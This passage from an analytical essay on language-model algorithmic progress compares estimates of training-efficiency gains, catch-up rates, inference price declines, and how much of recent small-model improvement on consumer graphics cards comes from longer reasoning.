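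They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, which processes text one token at a time. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times they would have got by multiplying the separate gains. Including generous estimates from other research for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raised the total to about 76x, which is about 1/290 of 22,000x.

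The missing gains appeared when Gundlach and colleagues varied the scale. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted the loss of the best models at each compute budget C to

L = 1.9 + A·C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, and its advantage grows too. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4. According to the curves, its advantage is about 77x at the scale of 2017 training runs and slightly more than doubles each time the Transformer's compute rises tenfold.

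A Transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, close to a modern Transformer's, so the many small refinements since 2017 seem to help about equally at every scale.

The Chinchilla correction is the other change whose value grows with compute. The earlier rule by Kaplan and colleagues increased the recommended number of parameters as C^0.73, compared with C^0.5 for an even split between parameters and data. If the compute budget grows by a factor of 1,000, the model becomes about 155 times larger under Kaplan's rule but only 32 times larger under the even split. Kaplan's rule therefore wastes more compute as training runs get larger.

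Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Multiplier | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else counted, including mixtures of experts | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360x | 100% |

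The total corresponds to 2.1x a year. At 10¹⁶ operations, however, the estimated gain over the same period is only about 20x, or 1.3x a year. Someone limited to runs of this size would have gained less from algorithms than from hardware, which improves about 32-fold in ten years under Moore's law.

An RTX 5090 running at its full 16-bit rate performs 10¹⁶ operations in under a minute, so that budget is tiny even for a hobbyist. In a month, the same card can perform about 5 × 10²⁰ operations. Interpolating between the two published totals gives a gain of roughly 1,000x at the month-long budget, or 1.9x a year. Having little compute was therefore a severe handicap for toy models, but a fairly mild one for anyone who could run a good graphics card for a month.

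These results depend on a long extrapolation. The 2023 compute budget is tens of thousands of times larger than that of the experiment's biggest runs, which took three days on eight older graphics processors. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The Transformer and Chinchilla changes still accounted for most of it. The models also processed only 128 tokens at a time, which may understate the Transformer's advantage, because it probably handles long passages better than an LSTM does.

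Gundlach and colleagues put the gap between their total and the earlier estimate at a factor of 6.5. This understates the gap, because the earlier estimate of 22,000x covers 2014 to 2023, while their total of 3,360x covers 2012 to 2023. A halving every eight months over the full eleven years would give about 90,000x, which leaves a factor of nearly 30 to explain. Better data could explain a good part of it, since the total in the table leaves data out and the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment found a 12-fold gain from data alone between 2019 and 2025. The older estimate may also be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite 2025 work by Whitfill, who argues that correcting for the link between newer methods and larger budgets could reduce it by about a factor of ten.

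If gains depend on scale, the measured rate also depends on the older method chosen for comparison. Suppose developers train the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more compute and invent nothing. Its efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because LSTMs fall further behind as scale increases. The measured rate is zero if the comparison is with an ordinary dense Transformer, because the mixture-of-experts model is always about twice as efficient.

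By 2023, small models were already Transformers and their developers already knew the Chinchilla result, so the two changes that make up 88% of the historical gain can't have contributed much to their improvement since then. The study by Gundlach and colleagues ends in 2023 and doesn't cover reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how fast methods have improved after that.

Researchers disagree about how much the finding should change expectations. Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress, partly because an invention that helps only at large scale is hard to recognise in small experiments. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that scale-dependence is only weak evidence against inferring future progress from past progress. It finds stronger evidence that governments could not hold back algorithmic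 progress without also limiting compute.

### Training compute for a fixed capability score

Loss on Wikipedia text is a poor guide to whether a model can write software or pass an exam. Benchmarks measure such skills more directly, but models soon reach the top of each one, so no single benchmark covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine many benchmarks into one scale, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method with updated data and rescaled numbers. The method assumes that

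score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73% and a model two units above it scores 88%.

A computer program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with at least four benchmarks per model. Stretching or shifting the whole scale would fit the scores equally well, so the scale is fixed by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and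 a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

A single capability score can't fully describe a model. Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, do better than this score predicts on a software benchmark and worse on a test that involves images. But the predictions match actual results well for benchmarks where many models have been tested.

To estimate algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues relate capability to training compute F:

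C = k·ln F + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimate k from families of models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes, which should isolate the effect of compute. With k fixed, they calculate b for each leading model and measure how fast it rises. They find that k is 0.168 and b rises by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

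The estimate of k comes from only twelve models, in three of Meta's Llama families, and the families disagree.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Annual gain in training efficiency | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5x | 2–10x |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4x | 1–10x |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x | 7–50x |

A low k means extra compute improves a model only a little, so the method attributes more of the improvement to algorithms. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in k change the estimate a lot. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range runs from 1x to 50x.

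Other reasonable choices give 2.7x to 9x. The low figure comes from estimating k across all models with known compute, which uses far more data but counts some algorithmic progress as the effect of compute, since larger models also tend to be newer. The high figure comes from following the models with the best algorithms, whether or not they were the most capable. Given these ranges, 6x a year does not clearly conflict with the loss-based estimate of 2.8x, especially as benchmark scores also reflect later training, which the loss-based estimate leaves out.

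The same equation implies that, with training compute held constant, better algorithms would improve the best models by about 0.3 units a year, just over half of the 0.55 units a year they have actually gained. This estimate assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, which Ho and colleagues say they had too little data to test.

### Catch-up progress

The highest estimates come from measuring how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model falls. As a check on their main result, Ho and colleagues sorted models into narrow bands of capability and tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each band. That minimum fell by 2x to 400x a year, with a median of 10x. They consider the check unreliable because few models set a new minimum in any one band.

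A researcher who applied the same idea to more models found still faster progress. The researcher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index for models released between March 2023 and September 2025. At five-point intervals on the index, the researcher fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any before. The median rate of progress was 16x a year, and an average that gave more weight to scores with better data was 57x.

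The rates at individual scores ranged from 2x to about 30,000x. The highest rate starts from xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released about a week later, reached the same level with far less. The rate is so high because Grok 3 was inefficient, not because someone invented a vastly better algorithm that week. Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowers the average to 44x and keeps the median at 16x, so a few inefficient models don't explain the whole result.

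Errors in the compute estimates also push up the estimated rate. The method always picks the model with the lowest compute estimate, so a model whose compute is underestimated can easily set a record. Newer models may also have had more training aimed at these benchmarks. Overall, the researcher put the rate at about 20x a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2x and 200x.

A comparison of two Alibaba models shows that rapid catch-up is not just an artefact of the method. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and took about a tenth of the training compute. With reasoning, it clearly beats the older model. Even the base versions, which don't use long reasoning, are close in capability. A tenfold saving in that time equals about 40x a year, though a single pair of models can't establish a trend.

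Catch-up should be faster than progress at the frontier, since followers can borrow the leaders' methods and train on their models' outputs. A follower's total doesn't include the compute used to train the leading model. In the earlier example of a 4B student with a 32B teacher, counting only the student's training leaves out the compute used to run the teacher and understates the total by a factor of 3.7, even before including the teacher's training. The first developer to reach a new level may also use extra compute to get there quickly, so the next one can easily use less.

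A company trying to build the world's most capable model has no better model to learn from. Its progress depends on new methods and more compute, and we can infer little about that progress from the 16x and 60x rates.

### The price of running a model

In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues measured the cost of running models rather than training them. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token that any provider charged. They then estimated how fast the price of reaching a given score fell between April 2024 and late 2025. Their largest sample had 93 models, on GPQA Diamond.

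Among the models that offered the best value, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The number of tokens matters because a reasoning model can be cheap per token and still expensive per answer. Cottier and colleagues had earlier found that the price per token fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year.

Some of the price decline came from cheaper hardware and some from competition. To isolate the effect of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which any company can host, so competition should keep prices close to cost. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left an estimated algorithmic improvement of about 3x a year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes sets this figure beside the eight-month halving, but the two rates describe different costs, so their similarity doesn't show that they are the same trend.

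The average also combines very different rates. Before these adjustments, prices fell 31x a year for models in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores but only 1.7x in the lowest. The data for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, included only 19 models, too few to rule out zero progress. The data cover about a year and a half, so a few changes in pricing strategy could have a large effect on the estimates. A lower price may also reflect fewer active parameters, which doesn't reduce the memory a model needs.

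### Why training compute no longer measures cost well

Reasoning models get better answers by generating more tokens, which shifts some of the compute from training to use. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate by Ho and Berg that switching to reasoning models is equivalent to a 10-fold increase in pretraining compute. If we count only training compute, this is a tenfold gain in efficiency, but that leaves out the compute used to generate the extra tokens.

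The effect on the catch-up rates could be large. A tenfold gain spread over two years amounts to 3.2x a year. Removing it would reduce 16x to about 5x, and 60x to about 19x. This correction is crude, because the switch did not affect every score on the index equally, but it shows how a one-time change can raise a measured annual rate.

Whether training or use takes more compute depends on how much people use the model. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as use, so the two totals are equal once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens reaches that point after processing 30 trillion. Ignoring prompts, that is 60 billion answers of 500 tokens each. If long reasoning brings each answer to 24,000 tokens, it is 1.25 billion answers, about a fiftieth as many.

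Whether Qwen3-30B-A3B is more efficient than Qwen2.5-72B depends on whether we measure training or use. It took a tenth of the training compute, but with reasoning it costs more to use, because its price per token is similar and it generates many more tokens. A user with a fixed machine has to wait for those extra tokens.

### From training efficiency to parameters

None of these rates directly gives the number of parameters a model needs. The Chinchilla finding allows a rough conversion: the best model size for a given compute budget, called the compute-optimal size, grows about as the square root of that budget. *The Price of Progress* uses the same approximation. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year, the compute-optimal model for that capability shrinks by a factor of √g each year.

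The parameter figures in the next table are calculated from this rule, not taken from published estimates, except that the last row starts from the Densing Law's own doubling time of three and a half months. The final column shows how many parameters a capability that now needs 70 billion would need in two years.

| Estimate | Training efficiency, per year | Reduction in parameters, per year | Halving time for parameters | 70B model after two years |
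|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-dependent estimate, at 10¹⁶ operations | 1.3x | 1.1x | 63 months | 54B |
| Scale-dependent estimate, at 2023 scale | 2.1x | 1.4x | 22 months | 33B |
| Fixed loss | About 3x | 1.7x | 15 months | 23B |
| Fixed capability score | 6x | 2.4x | 9 months | 12B |
| Catch-up, median | 16x | 4x | 6 months | 4.4B |
| Catch-up, weighted average | 60x | 7.7x | 4 months | 1.2B |
| Densing Law | – | 11x | 3.5 months | 0.6B |

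Even the highest estimate of training efficiency gains implies a slower reduction in parameters than the Densing Law does. Training efficiency would have to improve about 116-fold a year to match the law through this rule alone.

The square-root rule is only approximate. With the published Chinchilla constants, the optimal model size grows as C^0.45, which lowers the figure for 60x from 7.7x to 6.3x. The rule also assumes that models are dense, that gains are the same at every scale, and that developers always train at the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters.

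It also assumes that better methods improve the use of parameters and data equally. If each training token became twice as useful and parameters stayed as they were, a developer could reach the old loss with the same model and half the tokens. Training compute would halve, but the compute-optimal model would stay the same size. If parameters alone became twice as useful, the model would shrink by half.

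The historical evidence suggests that data efficiency improved more than parameter efficiency. Ho and colleagues compared pairs of models from different years and estimated how much of the performance improvement came from more parameters, more data, better use of parameters and better use of data. Between a 2012 network and GPT-3, better use of data accounted for 16.8% of the improvement and better use of parameters for 2.1%. In every pair, data efficiency contributed about six to eight times as much as parameter efficiency. These figures are shares of an improvement, not growth rates, so they can't be used directly in the formula. But they suggest that the square-root rule overstates how much compute-optimal models shrank in that period.

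Prices provide a separate check. If the computation needed to run a model of a given quality falls 3x a year, and is proportional to active parameters, then active parameters also fall about 3x a year. Under the square-root rule, this means training efficiency improves about 9x a year, which is between the ECI estimate and the catch-up median. But inference can also get cheaper through shorter answers or better serving software, so active parameters may be falling more slowly.

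The parameters needed to match LLaMA-65B's score on MMLU fell about fivefold a year between 2023 and 2025, faster than the 2.4x implied by the ECI estimate. Overtraining could account for much of the difference. Under the published Chinchilla constants, a developer can replace a 70B model with a 10B one by using about 50% more training compute. Spread over two years, that sevenfold reduction is 2.6x a year, which combines with the ECI rate to give about 6.5x. Under the refitted constants, replacing the 70B model with a 35B one already takes 30% more compute, and the combined rate is only about 3.5x, so the observed rate lies between the two results.

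Mixtures of experts can widen the gap further if researchers count only active parameters. Training compute fell about 10-fold from Qwen2.5-72B to Qwen3-30B-A3B, which by the square-root rule implies a 3.2-fold drop in parameters. Active parameters instead fell 24-fold, while total parameters fell only 2.4-fold.

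## What one machine can run now, and how much comes from longer reasoning

Converting training efficiency into parameters takes several assumptions. A more direct way to measure progress on fixed hardware is to hold the model's size or the device constant and track scores over time. The gains since 2023 are large on either measure. But many newer models write thousands of reasoning tokens before they answer, so part of the gain comes from running the same machine for longer.

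### Scores at a fixed model size

For each year, the table lists an open model near 8 billion parameters and one near 30 billion, each with a leading score on GPQA Diamond. It also includes two mixture-of-experts models, each with just over 30 billion total parameters but only 3 billion active. Epoch AI collected the scores up to August 2025 from independent evaluators and developers. The 2026 scores are Artificial Analysis results reported by Design for Online and Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 9B (Reasoning)* (2026). Dataconomy prints the 9B model's score as 806%, evidently a misprint for 80.6%.

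| Size | Year | Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Reasoning | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 8B | 2023 | Mistral 7B | 7.2B | 7.2B | Off | 18.0% |
| Near 8B | 2024 | Llama 3 8B | 8.0B | 8.0B | Off | 30.0% |
| Near 8B | 2025 | EXAONE Deep 7.8B | 7.8B | 7.8B | On | 62.6% |
| Near 8B | 2026 | Qwen3.5 9B | 9.7B | 9.7B | On | 80.6% |
| Near 30B | 2023 | Yi-34B | 34B | 34B | Off | – |
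| Near 30B | 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 33B | 33B | On | 56.0% |
| Near 30B | 2025 | EXAONE 4.0 32B | 32B | 32B | On | 74.0% |
| Near 30B | 2026 | Qwen3.6 27B | 27B | 27B | On | 84.2% |
| Mixture | 2025 | Qwen3 30B-A3B, July version | 3B | 31B | On | 71.0% |
| Mixture | 2026 | Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 3B | 36B | On | 84.1% |

Mistral 7B scored below the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA Diamond, so the benchmark can't measure progress between 2023 and 2024 at this size. The biggest gain came between April 2024 and March 2025, when small reasoning models arrived and the score for models with about 8B parameters doubled. A year later, a 9.7B model had outscored the best 32B model of July 2025.

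Differences of a few points mean little on this test. Qwen reports 87.8% for Qwen3.6 27B, 3.6 points above the independent result, and the 9B and 27B models in the table are also 3.6 points apart. Scores above 80% leave little room for improvement, so future gains will look smaller however much the models improve.

Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, has an ECI of 117.0 in Epoch AI's data but no GPQA Diamond score. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, with almost the same total size, reached 145.0 less than two and a half years later. That 28-point rise is slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the same index.

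### How far one graphics card trails the frontier

In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. It fitted a trend line to each group and averaged the time gap between the two lines. The gap was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 7.4 on GPQA Diamond and 12.4 on LM Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers.

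Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result is consistent with this, since votes on people's own questions are harder to train for than a fixed exam. But small models were catching up on LM Arena, gaining 125 rating points a year while frontier models gained 80.

The device also changed during the study. Epoch AI limited models to 28 billion parameters while the 24 GB RTX 4090 was NVIDIA's top consumer card, and to 40 billion once the 32 GB RTX 5090 replaced it. Both limits assume 4-bit weights and an 8,000-token conversation, which takes up about 6.6 GB of memory. Long reasoning uses more memory as well as more time. By Epoch AI's estimate, a 20,000-token answer raises the 6.6 GB to about 15 GB, which would leave room on the RTX 5090 for only about 25 billion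 parameters.

In a later analysis of open models of any size, Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 ECI points. Most of these open models are far too large to run on a consumer graphics card.

For models that do fit, the lag in April 2026 was about a year. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B's ECI of 145.0 falls between those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which came out in March and April 2025. Qwen3.6 27B came out 10 to 13 months after frontier models first scored 84% or 85% on GPQA Diamond. These comparisons use individual models rather than trend lines, so they don't prove that the lag has grown since 2025.

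A newer model may have shortened the lag. Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna (Willison, 2026) and one point below two open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Luna has an ECI of 156.2, a level the frontier first reached in February 2026. If Qwen 3.8 27B also matched Luna on other benchmarks, its lag in August 2026 would be about six months.

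Saad-Falcon and Narayan, in *From Minions to OpenJarvis*, also put the lag at 6 to 12 months for most personal tasks, but say cloud models still do better at coding and at agentic work, in which a model carries out a series of actions such as browsing websites. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 27B (Reasoning) vs. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* supports this. On an automation benchmark, the small model scores 11.0% and Google's frontier model, released two months earlier, scores 35.4%. The small model scores higher on another test in the same comparison.

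A laptop comparison comes closer to holding the device fixed. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), the most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory throughout the two years to May 2026, though its memory bandwidth rose by about half. Over that time, the score of the best open model it could run rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. The highest-scoring model in 2026 was DeepSeek V4 Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 284 billion total parameters that fits in memory only if most of its weights take about 2 bits each. Qwen3.6 27B scores one point less and needs about 15 GB, so a computer with much less memory could have had nearly the same gain.

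The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. At that rate the score would be about 102 by May 2027, above the top of the scale, but the article gives 75 for that date. The ratio also depends on the version of the index. Design for Online's *Qwen3.6 35B A3B (Non-reasoning)* gives that model 31.5 points, while Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 35B A3B (Non-reasoning) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, using a newer version, gives it 15.

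### Intelligence per watt

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues at Stanford University and Together AI (2025) measured progress by dividing a model's accuracy by the processor's average power draw. They tested more than 20 models, each with at most 20 billion active parameters, on eight kinds of processor, using about a million questions. Nearly half the questions came from real ChatGPT conversations and nearly half from a collection of reasoning problems. For the ChatGPT questions, a model's answer counted as correct if an AI judge rated it at least as good as the answer from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model.

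The comparison over time pairs a leading local model with a leading local processor for each year. The table's power row is accuracy divided by accuracy per watt.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
| Active parameters | 12.9B | 8B | 5.1B |
| Total parameters | 47B | 8B | 117B |
| Processor | NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 | NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada | Apple M4 Max |
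| Accuracy | 23.2% | 48.7% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy per watt | 0.00079 | 0.00180 | 0.00418 |
| Implied average power | 293 W | 271 W | 171 W |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better chips. The 3.1 is the ratio of 71.3% to 23.2%, and the 1.7 matches the fall in power.

Accuracy gains can't compound indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. From 71.3%, better models could raise accuracy on these questions by at most a factor of 1.4, and at the 2023–2025 rate they would reach that limit in about seven months. After that, accuracy per watt could rise only through lower power. Researchers would need harder questions to measure further progress, and the old growth rate would not apply to those.

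From Mixtral to gpt-oss-120b, active parameters fell by a factor of 2.5, but total parameters, which determine how much memory a model needs, rose by the same factor. Mixtral at 4 bits barely fits in the 24 GB of the 2023 card. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b takes up 63 GB, so someone who kept that card could not have run the 2025 model on it. The jump in accuracy from 2023 to 2024 is better evidence of progress on the same card, since Llama 3.1 8B needs far less memory than Mixtral.

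Two choices of baseline probably make the gains look larger. NVIDIA's data sheet for the Quadro RTX 6000 dates from March 2019, so the hardware factor covers more than two years of progress. The paper lists the 2023 model as "Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1", the name of the version without instruction tuning. If the researchers used that version, some of the later improvement on chat questions came from comparing it with models trained for conversation.

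Accuracy per watt also leaves out time. If a model reasons for ten times as long at the same power, it uses ten times the energy, but only the change in accuracy affects its score. This matters because gpt-oss-120b writes reasoning tokens and the two earlier models don't. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore also report accuracy per joule, which includes time. It rose 18-fold, and they attribute a factor of 3.1 to models and 5.9 to hardware. But a model with fewer active parameters runs faster on any chip, so part of the 5.9 may come from the models.

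Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that local models can answer 88.7% of the questions. That figure counts a question as answered if any of the local models got it right, so it assumes a perfect way of choosing among them. The best single model answered 71.3%. All the questions were single requests. In a summary of the study, the researchers say that local models can trail frontier models by up to 45 percentage points on work such as using tools or reading long documents.

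### The cost of a long answer

The computation for an answer is about twice the active parameters times the tokens generated, so a model with a third of the active parameters saves computation only if it generates less than three times as many tokens. On the Artificial Analysis index, Qwen3.5 9B generates too many tokens to save computation over the 27B model of the same family. The 9B model needs reasoning to reach its score of 32, while the 27B model scores 37 with reasoning off, using only 25 million tokens for the whole index (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

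| Model | Active parameters | Output tokens | Operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning | 9.7B | 260 million | 5.0 × 10¹⁸ | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, no reasoning | 27B | 25 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 37 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, reasoning | 27B | 98 million | 5.3 × 10¹⁸ | 42 |

With reasoning, the smaller model does 3.7 times as much computation as the larger one does without it, and still scores 5 points lower. At 4 bits per weight, an RTX 5090's bandwidth would let the smaller model finish the index in about eight days and the larger one in just over two. When both models reason, the larger one scores 10 points higher for about the same computation. The smaller model's only advantage is that it needs less memory, which makes it the choice for someone with an 8 GB card. The larger 27B model is the better choice for anyone who can fit it.

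A mixture of experts, however, can use reasoning tokens in place of active parameters and still do less computation than a dense model. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B with reasoning scores 43.5 on the index, while the dense Qwen3.6 27B without reasoning scores 37.1, and both fit on an RTX 5090. The mixture has a ninth of the active parameters, so it does less computation as long as it writes fewer than nine times as many tokens. The substitution works here only because the mixture stores more total parameters than the dense model.

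This calculation underestimates the time needed for very long answers, because generation slows as the conversation grows. On recent MacBook Pros, it slows by 30% to 50% after about 10,000 tokens, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

Many recent models let the user turn reasoning off, which gives the cleanest test of how much it adds. The next table uses Artificial Analysis results for two Qwen models from April 2026, as reported by Design for Online. The larger dense model's scores with reasoning off come from Design for Online's *Qwen3.6 27B (Non-reasoning)* (2026).

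| Test | 27B, off | 27B, on | 35B-A3B, off | 35B-A3B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 82.9% | 84.2% | 81.7% | 84.1% |
| Intelligence Index | 37.1 | 45.8 | 31.5 | 43.5 |
| Coding Index | 26.6 | 36.5 | 17.6 | 35.1 |
| Agentic Index | 57.4 | 64.5 | 55.4 | 65.1 |

Reasoning adds only 1 to 2 points on GPQA Diamond but 9 to 12 on the broader index. It helps most with coding, though the mixture-of-experts model's low coding score without reasoning may exaggerate the effect. On one scientific programming test included in that score, the model gets 1.3% without reasoning and 35.8% with it. A gap that wide suggests that, without reasoning, the model often failed to give its answer in the required form.

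These scores give an estimate of how much of the progress since 2024 depends on reasoning. Qwen2.5 32B, from September 2024, scored 47.0% on GPQA Diamond. Qwen3.6 27B scored 37.2 points higher with reasoning on and 35.9 points higher with it off, so 97% of the gain remains with reasoning off. On the Artificial Analysis index, the comparison has to start from the larger Qwen2.5 72B, which scored 16, and about 70% of the gain remains.

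So most of the improvement came from the weights, though the effects of the weights and longer reasoning aren't fully separate, because training a model to reason also changes the answers it gives with reasoning off. A model with reasoning off can also still work through a problem in the answer itself. Epoch AI reports that the answers of non-reasoning models have been getting 2.2 times as long each year. At that rate, answers would have become about 3.5 times as long over the 19 months between these Qwen models, so even the scores with reasoning off may come partly from the extra time spent writing longer answers.

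### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

Developers teach models to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. This can improve answers of a given length, and it can also help a model use longer answers well. On a fixed machine, only the first kind of improvement comes without adding computing time per answer.

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published one chart of scores on a mathematics competition against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and another against the compute used to answer. One researcher compared the slopes and found that 100 times as much compute for answering raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. By this estimate, using ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning raises the score about as much as letting the model write three times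 as many tokens.

The researcher had earlier found that when developers first turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model, most of the gain comes from longer answers. In one example, training somewhat improved answers of the original length, but letting the model write about 30 times as much produced a larger gain. Later training has shortened the answers needed to reach a given score. OpenAI's o3 needs about three times as many tokens as the newer GPT-5 to reach the same score on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench. If a developer achieved the same reduction in a small open model, people running it would get the same quality in about a third of the time.

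Such gains may come to require much more compute. Early reasoning models used perhaps 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the main training run, so developers could increase it tenfold while barely raising the total. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as the main run, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. The researcher concluded in October 2025 that developers had nearly run out of room to scale up reinforcement learning with so little additional compute, and that more progress would have to come from longer answers.

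Longer answers are a poor substitute for a larger model if the researcher's other estimate is right. By that estimate, 1,000 times as much compute per answer gives roughly the same improvement as 100 times as much training compute. Under the square-root rule, a model trained with 100 times the compute is ten times as large and does ten times as much computation per token. To match it, the small model would need about 100 times as much computation per answer as the large one. This figure is very rough and should vary a lot by task. A proof or a program with many dependent steps probably benefits more than most tasks from being written out at length.

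### Two rates of progress on the ECI

Progress at the frontier sped up when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI fitted separate trend lines to record-setting models with and without reasoning. Those without reasoning gained 6 ECI points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, while reasoning models gained 14 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

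In September 2024, the line for reasoning models started nearly 5 points above the older line, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate. Extending the older line to June 2026 puts it 18 points below the reasoning line. The initial jump explains only about a quarter of that gap, and the rest comes from the reasoning line's steeper slope.

The rest of the gap may not be due to reasoning. Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the steeper line also reflects better data, larger budgets and anything else that changed after early 2025. The line also doesn't show the slowdown one might expect from the end of cheap reinforcement learning. The record ECI score rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year. Longer answers could explain some of that rise, because the ECI doesn't limit how many tokens a model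 may use.

Models small enough for one graphics card show no sign of a similar acceleration. Microsoft's Phi-4, which has about 15 billion parameters and doesn't use reasoning tokens, reached 131.0 in December 2024. It scored 14 points higher than Yi-34B, a model more than twice its size released 13 months earlier. Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, using reasoning, scored another 14 points higher 16 months after Phi-4. Three models are a small sample, and the 90% interval for Yi-34B alone spans ten points. Still, small models were improving quickly before they used long reasoning, which agrees with the on-and-off comparison.

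### Cost and time per task

For reasoning models, cost per task is a better guide than price per token. In Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 27B vs Claude Sonnet 4.6*, the open Qwen model costs $0.29 per task and scores 38 on a newer version of the index, while Anthropic's Sonnet costs $1.22 and scores 48. If the index were a percentage of tasks completed, each success would cost about $0.76 with Qwen and $2.54 with Sonnet.

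That calculation favours the small model too much. The index averages several kinds of score and isn't a success rate. Someone also has to notice and deal with each failed attempt, which may cost more than the tokens did. And if the small model can never complete a task, its price per success on that task is infinite.

Company prices are also a poor measure of progress on a fixed machine, because its owner mainly spends time, not money, to run a model. In the Artificial Analysis comparison, Qwen3.6 27B costs about half as much per token as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but takes 109 seconds to complete a typical request, against 35 seconds for Google's model. Qwen generates tokens half as fast, which accounts for a factor of two, and longer output probably accounts for much of the rest. Both models ran on their providers' hardware, and a home machine could be slower still.

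### When longer reasoning is a gain on a fixed machine

Whether longer reasoning counts as a gain depends on how long the user can wait. If the user will wait one minute for an answer from an RTX 5090, memory bandwidth limits a dense 27B model at 4 bits to about 8,000 tokens, and a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters to about 72,000. Some reasoning models average tens of thousands of tokens per answer on the Artificial Analysis index. The mixture-of-experts model could finish many answers of that length within the minute, but the dense model would often have to stop early or answer without reasoning. A benchmark score reached with 24,000 tokens is therefore a poor guide to how well the dense model would perform for this user.

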